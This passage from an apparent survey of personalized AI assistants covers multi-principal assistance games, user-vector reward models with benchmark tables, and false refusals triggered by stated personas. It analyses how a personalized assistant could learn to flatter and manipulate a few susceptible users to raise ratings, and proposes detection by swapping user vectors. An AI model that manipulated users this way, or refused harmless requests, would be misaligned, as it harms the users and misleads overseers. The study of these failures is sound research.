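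*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies such shared actions. Each human demonstrates what she wants, and a robot then acts to maximize a collective measure, such as the sum of everyone's rewards. The humans and the robot no longer share one reward function, so a human may gain by misrepresenting what she wants.

Some procedures avoid this problem by giving every human a strategy that is best for her whatever the others do. Fickinger and colleagues adapted Allan Gibbard's 1973 theorem from voting theory to show how few such procedures exist. If the demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does later, any such procedure without randomness must either allow only two outcomes or let one human dictate the result.

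They also searched for misleading demonstrations in a simulation with two humans on a small grid. An honest demonstration was best when the humans wanted similar things, but when their wishes conflicted, the search found a misleading route that served one human better than the honest route.

Lying becomes less attractive when the demonstrations have real consequences. Suppose a person's favourite option is worth 0.5 to her each time and her second choice 0.3. She makes 26 choices, and the robot then makes one. If she misleads the robot on three of her choices, she gives up at least $3 \times 0.2 = 0.6$, but the robot's single choice is worth at most 0.5 to her. This protection only works if humans make many choices for each one the robot makes, and a deployed assistant would usually act far more often than its principals demonstrate.

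Even when people demonstrate their preferences honestly, the robot may not learn which option is best for the group. Suppose two people value one trip at 0.51 and another at 0.49, while a third values only the second trip, at 1. The second trip is better in total, by 1.98 to 1.02. But perfectly rational people demonstrate only their favourites, so the robot sees two demonstrations of the first trip and one of the second. It would see the same demonstrations if the first two people cared only about the first trip. Fickinger and colleagues proved that the robot's loss can then grow in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas for a single perfectly rational human, knowing her favourite is enough.

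### Preferences that change every round

An assistant may also serve one principal at a time while the wishes it has to meet keep changing, either because she changes her mind or because a different person arrives. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues developed the first efficient learning algorithms with a proven guarantee for this kind of repeated assistance game. Let OPT be the total reward, over $T$ rounds, of the best fixed pair of human and assistant policies, chosen with hindsight. The algorithms earn on average at least

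$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right)\text{OPT} - \tilde{O}(T^{3/4}),$$

where $1 - 1/e$ is about 0.63 and $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms. The shortfall in the second term grows more slowly than $T$, so it shrinks per round: playing 16 times as many rounds roughly halves it. If the human and the assistant agree on a code beforehand, the shortfall grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, and four times as many rounds are enough to halve it. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a share above 63 per cent unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

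The human's algorithm plans for both players and rarely changes its plan, which gives the assistant time to learn the best response to each human action. This works only if a real person follows the algorithm and the assistant sees the reward after every round.

Even the best fixed pair can leave rare wishes unmet. Suppose the principal has three possible signals but four possible wishes, each of which needs a different response. The wishes arise in 40, 30, 20 and 10 of every 100 rounds, and meeting one earns 1 point. The best pair meets the three most common wishes but never the fourth, earning 90 points. The guarantee covers only about 57 of those points, before subtracting the shortfall, so an assistant could satisfy it by meeting just two of the wishes.

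### How personalization works

The simplest way to personalize an assistant is to add a description of the principal, or a summary of her past conversations, to its instructions. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) notes that long histories must be summarized to fit, which loses information. A summary might record that a traveller likes risky trips but omit that she avoids them before exams.

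Other methods learn a user vector $z$, a short list of numbers that represents the principal's preferences. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer it from a few of her choices. A neural network, the encoder, maps these choices to a probability distribution over $z$. A reward model then uses $z$ to score answers, and the noisily rational formula turns those scores into predictions of her other choices.

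Finally, reinforcement learning trains a policy that takes $z$ as an input, so one assistant can behave differently with different people. In a simulated maze where users wanted a robot to go to different places, a pooled reward model led the robot to a place that suited none of them. The personalized robot usually reached the place its user wanted.

Poddar and colleagues also tested how accurately reward models based on language models predicted simulated users' choices. In one dataset, two users agreed on the best and worst of four pets but disagreed about the middle two. In the others, each user judged answers by one criterion, such as helpfulness or honesty.

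| Test | Pooled model, % correct | Model with a range of scores | Personalized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all comparisons | 94.9 | 95.0 | 100 |
| Pets, disagreements only | 63.3 | 70.6 | 100 |
| Two users with different criteria | 49.8 | 49.6 | 74.8 |
| Four users with different criteria | 53.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 |

The researchers removed comparisons on which users with different criteria all agreed, which favours personalization. The test users also had the same preferences as the training users, so the model only had to recognise types of user it had seen in training.

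A third approach builds each person's reward function from shared parts:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y$ the answer. Each base function $\phi_k$ scores the answer in one respect, such as brevity, and $w_{u,k}$ is how much user $u$ cares about it. The traveller's penalties have the same form, with travel hours and missed connections as the two base functions. This approach is promising for unusual principals, because a new user's preferences can be a new combination of known base functions. It fails if she cares about something that none of them measures, as with the wheelchair user whose assistant compared hotels only by price and distance.

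### Results with users absent from training

Two papers from 2026 describe methods that use parts shared across users, and both report results for people not in the training data. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) infer a distribution for each user and compare it with learned preference styles to set that user's weights. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) look for starting weights that can be fitted to almost anyone with a small adjustment based on a few choices.

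The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which of two answers a held-out user preferred. The PRISM data come from real people's conversations with chatbots, and the Reddit data from real people's judgements of summaries. The two papers used different underlying models, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Data and paper | Pooled model, % correct | Poddar and colleagues' method | New method |
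|---|---|---|---|
| Very diverse simulated users, Lee and colleagues | 90.5 | 86.9 | 95.1 |
| PRISM, Lee and colleagues | 60.2 | 58.8 | 61.6 |
| PRISM, Cai and colleagues | 64.2 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Reddit, Lee and colleagues | 60.4 | 56.7 | 62.4 |
| Reddit, Cai and colleagues | 67.8 | 67.7 | 69.6 |

The new methods beat the pooled model by almost 5 points with simulated users but by only 1 to 2 points with real ones. Poddar and colleagues' method, which had done well with two or four artificial types, did slightly worse than the pooled model throughout. Another method, PReF, predicted the choices of very diverse simulated users with 94.4 per cent accuracy for users in its training data and 81.1 per cent for others.

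These comparisons are also a mild test. Cai and colleagues randomly split 1,287 PRISM users into training and test halves, so the held-out users are new individuals from the same population as the training users. Neither paper deliberately held out a combination of traits.

Cai and colleagues also found that, for the worst-served tenth of held-out PRISM users, their model predicted only 37.9 per cent of choices correctly, which is worse than random guessing. This does not prove that these users are unusual. If every user had ten test comparisons and the model had a 65 per cent chance of getting each one right, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 37 per cent by chance alone.

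Cai and colleagues gave hard-to-predict users more weight in training, a compromise between the average and worst-case aims. This raised accuracy for the bottom tenth of users by 0.7 points. Concentrating on the hardest half of users worked better than concentrating on the hardest tenth, even for the worst-served users. One possible reason is that some users are hard to predict because their choices are inconsistent, so the model learns little from extra training on those choices.

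*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) notes that other studies have also found that pooled models match or outperform personalized ones. Even when a personalized model does better, the gain may come from what it learned about people in general. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) describes a test for this, which replaces a user's vector with another user's or with the average of all users' vectors. If the model does just as well, its advantage did not come from information about that user.

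The benefit also varies between people. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tested 152 value profiles from a nationally representative survey in 1,501 scenarios where values conflict. Selecting only the values relevant to each request worked better than giving the model the whole profile, but the size of the gain depended on which values a person put first.

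### A wrong first impression

A personalized assistant can misjudge someone early and then prevent her from correcting the mistake. Suppose that after a few trips it infers that a cautious traveller is bold, and starts booking risky trips without asking her. Because she no longer chooses, it never sees her pick a safe trip, which even once might have changed its estimate.

Her silence can make the mistake worse. Suppose that, under the human model, a bold traveller leaves a risky booking in place nine times in ten and a cautious one does so one time in ten. If she leaves three such bookings in place out of politeness, the assistant's estimated odds that she is bold rise by a factor of $9^3 = 729$.

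Poddar and colleagues tested their method by reversing some of the answers it used to infer a user's vector. With a quarter of them reversed, it still predicted choices better than the pooled models. With half reversed, the answers carried no information, and the method did about as well as pooling. This is reassuring about random slips, but not about a run of untypical choices that all point the same way, such as those from one unusually hurried week.

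The assistant can also rely less on a doubtful estimate. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reduces the influence of the user vector when the evidence about the user's preferences is weak. *P-GenRM* (2026) groups users into prototypes to help with new users who have given little feedback, though this could bias its estimate of an unusual user towards a common type. Poddar and colleagues' robots achieved the same performance with half as many questions by choosing the most informative ones.

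Contradictory choices are harder to handle. Lee and colleagues' method combines a user's choices by adding up their precision, the inverse of their variance:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_u^2} = \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

Suppose an assistant estimates a person's preference on some scale from two choices, each with a variance of 1. If the choices suggest preferences at $-1$ and $+1$, the combined estimate has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5. Two choices that both suggest 0 give the same result. The estimate therefore cannot distinguish a person who is torn between two extremes from one who consistently likes the middle, although an assistant should probably question the first person and serve the second without asking.

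### Stated identity and refusals

Information about who the principal is can also change which requests an assistant refuses. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured false refusals, in which a model turns down a request it should answer. They gave 16 models 15 personas based on gender, race, religion or disability. They then asked the models to judge whether a text was polite, whether it was offensive, and whether one sentence followed from another.

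Some personas increased false refusals in some models. Model choice had a large effect, especially in tasks with sensitive content, and personas mattered less in more capable models. That trend is encouraging, but the effect of personas could still be small on average and large for a particular persona and model. The study also used persona prompts, so it does not show how often real users encounter such refusals.

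An assistant can personalize without relying on identity. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiments, adapting to the values relevant to a request worked better than adapting to demographic information. Developers can easily check whether a profile changes how often an assistant refuses by sending the same harmless request with and without the profile.

### Users who are open to manipulation

Personalization can reward manipulation where a uniform policy would not. Suppose an assistant learns from users' ratings, and all 100 of its users rate an honest answer 7 out of 10. A flattering answer that encourages a bad purchase gets a 2 from 98 of them and a 10 from the other two. Giving everyone the flattering answer would lower the average rating, but a personalized policy can raise it by flattering only those two users.

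| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 7.00 |
| Flattering with everyone | 2.16 |
| Flattering only with the two susceptible users | 7.06 |

A policy that treats all users alike has to be honest to score well, but one that takes a user vector can score slightly higher by manipulating the two susceptible users, as long as the vector identifies them. It plausibly could, since Poddar and colleagues' encoder separated two kinds of user from a few choices. The difference of 0.06 would be barely noticeable in an average score.

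The arithmetic shows that the incentive exists, but whether training produces the manipulative policy depends on how often the assistant tries manipulative answers and whether anything else penalizes them. Rewarding good outcomes instead of ratings would weaken the incentive, because users can give high ratings to poor service, as the simulated Llama users did in the study with 1,000 personas. Testers could detect manipulation that has already developed by swapping user vectors. If the assistant gives honest advice with most vectors and flattery with a few, they can see which users it has singled out.

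### Indulging impatience and appetite for risk

An assistant can also serve a principal badly by giving her exactly what she seems to want, as GPT-6 Sol did with impatient patients in the health tests. With risk, the assistant may mistake a false belief for a taste. Take the impatient, cautious traveller C, with $w_t = 3$ and $w_r = 40$, and suppose she thinks the risky trip goes wrong 5 per cent of the time instead of 20. She then expects it to take 3.45 hours on average, at a total cost of

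$$3 \times 3.45 + 0.05 \times 40 = 12.35,$$

so she prefers it to the sure trip, which costs 18. Its true cost is 22.4. A personalized assistant that assumes she knows the odds will conclude that she is bold and keep booking risky trips, at an average loss of 4.4 points each. A pooled assistant trained mostly on cautious travellers would have booked the sure trip. In this case, ignoring her individual choices would have protected her.

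One could object that adults may take risks, and that an assistant that corrects every bold choice is paternalistic. This objection is persuasive if she knows the odds, so the assistant should tell her the true figure before it treats her choice as a lasting preference. If she still wants the risky trip, the assistant can respect her wish without indulging her.

Another reply is to personalize only within limits, an idea Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues developed in a 2023 policy framework for personalized language models. For example, an assistant might shorten its explanations for an impatient patient but still ask every question that could reveal an emergency. Somebody then has to choose those questions, and a fixed list could also fail an unusual patient.

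### Learning when to keep quiet

Adapting to a principal can mean doing less for her. *ProPerSim* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) simulated people going about their day at home with an assistant that could make a suggestion every two and a half minutes. The 32 personas had different combinations of the Big Five personality traits. A language model playing each person rated each of the assistant's decisions, including decisions to stay silent, with one point each for content, frequency, timing and manner.

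Each persona had its own copy of the assistant. At every step the assistant produced two candidate responses, and at the end of each day it trained on which one the persona had rated higher. At first it used every opportunity to speak, making about 24 suggestions an hour, but by the end it made about six. The average score rose from 2.2 to 3.3 out of 4 during the 14-day simulation, and the share of suggestions that scored at least 3 rose from 51 to 72 per cent.

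The gain was very uneven:

| Persona | First day | Last day | Last day, untrained assistant that could see past ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best served | 2.26 | 3.82 | 2.41 |
| Worst served | 1.93 | 2.53 | 2.37 |

The assistant did best with a persona who liked creative prompts and had a regular routine. It did worst with one who wanted demanding analytical material between 6 and 9 a.m. and reflective suggestions after 9 p.m. After two weeks of training, it served this second persona only slightly better than an untrained assistant did.

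Personas with low openness to new experience also gained more than those with high openness. Kim and colleagues suggest that training mainly reinforced suggestions that had already been well received, which suits people who do not want novelty. The assistant also learned only from immediate ratings, so training did not reward suggestions that someone would appreciate only a month later.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from personalization. Hardly anyone would want a suggestion every two and a half minutes, so a single assistant trained on all 32 personas would probably have learned to interrupt less too. Kim and colleagues compared their assistant only with untrained ones. Pairing each persona with an assistant trained on a different one would help show how much personalization mattered. If the scores stayed near 3.3, the assistants would have learned mostly what everyone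 wants.
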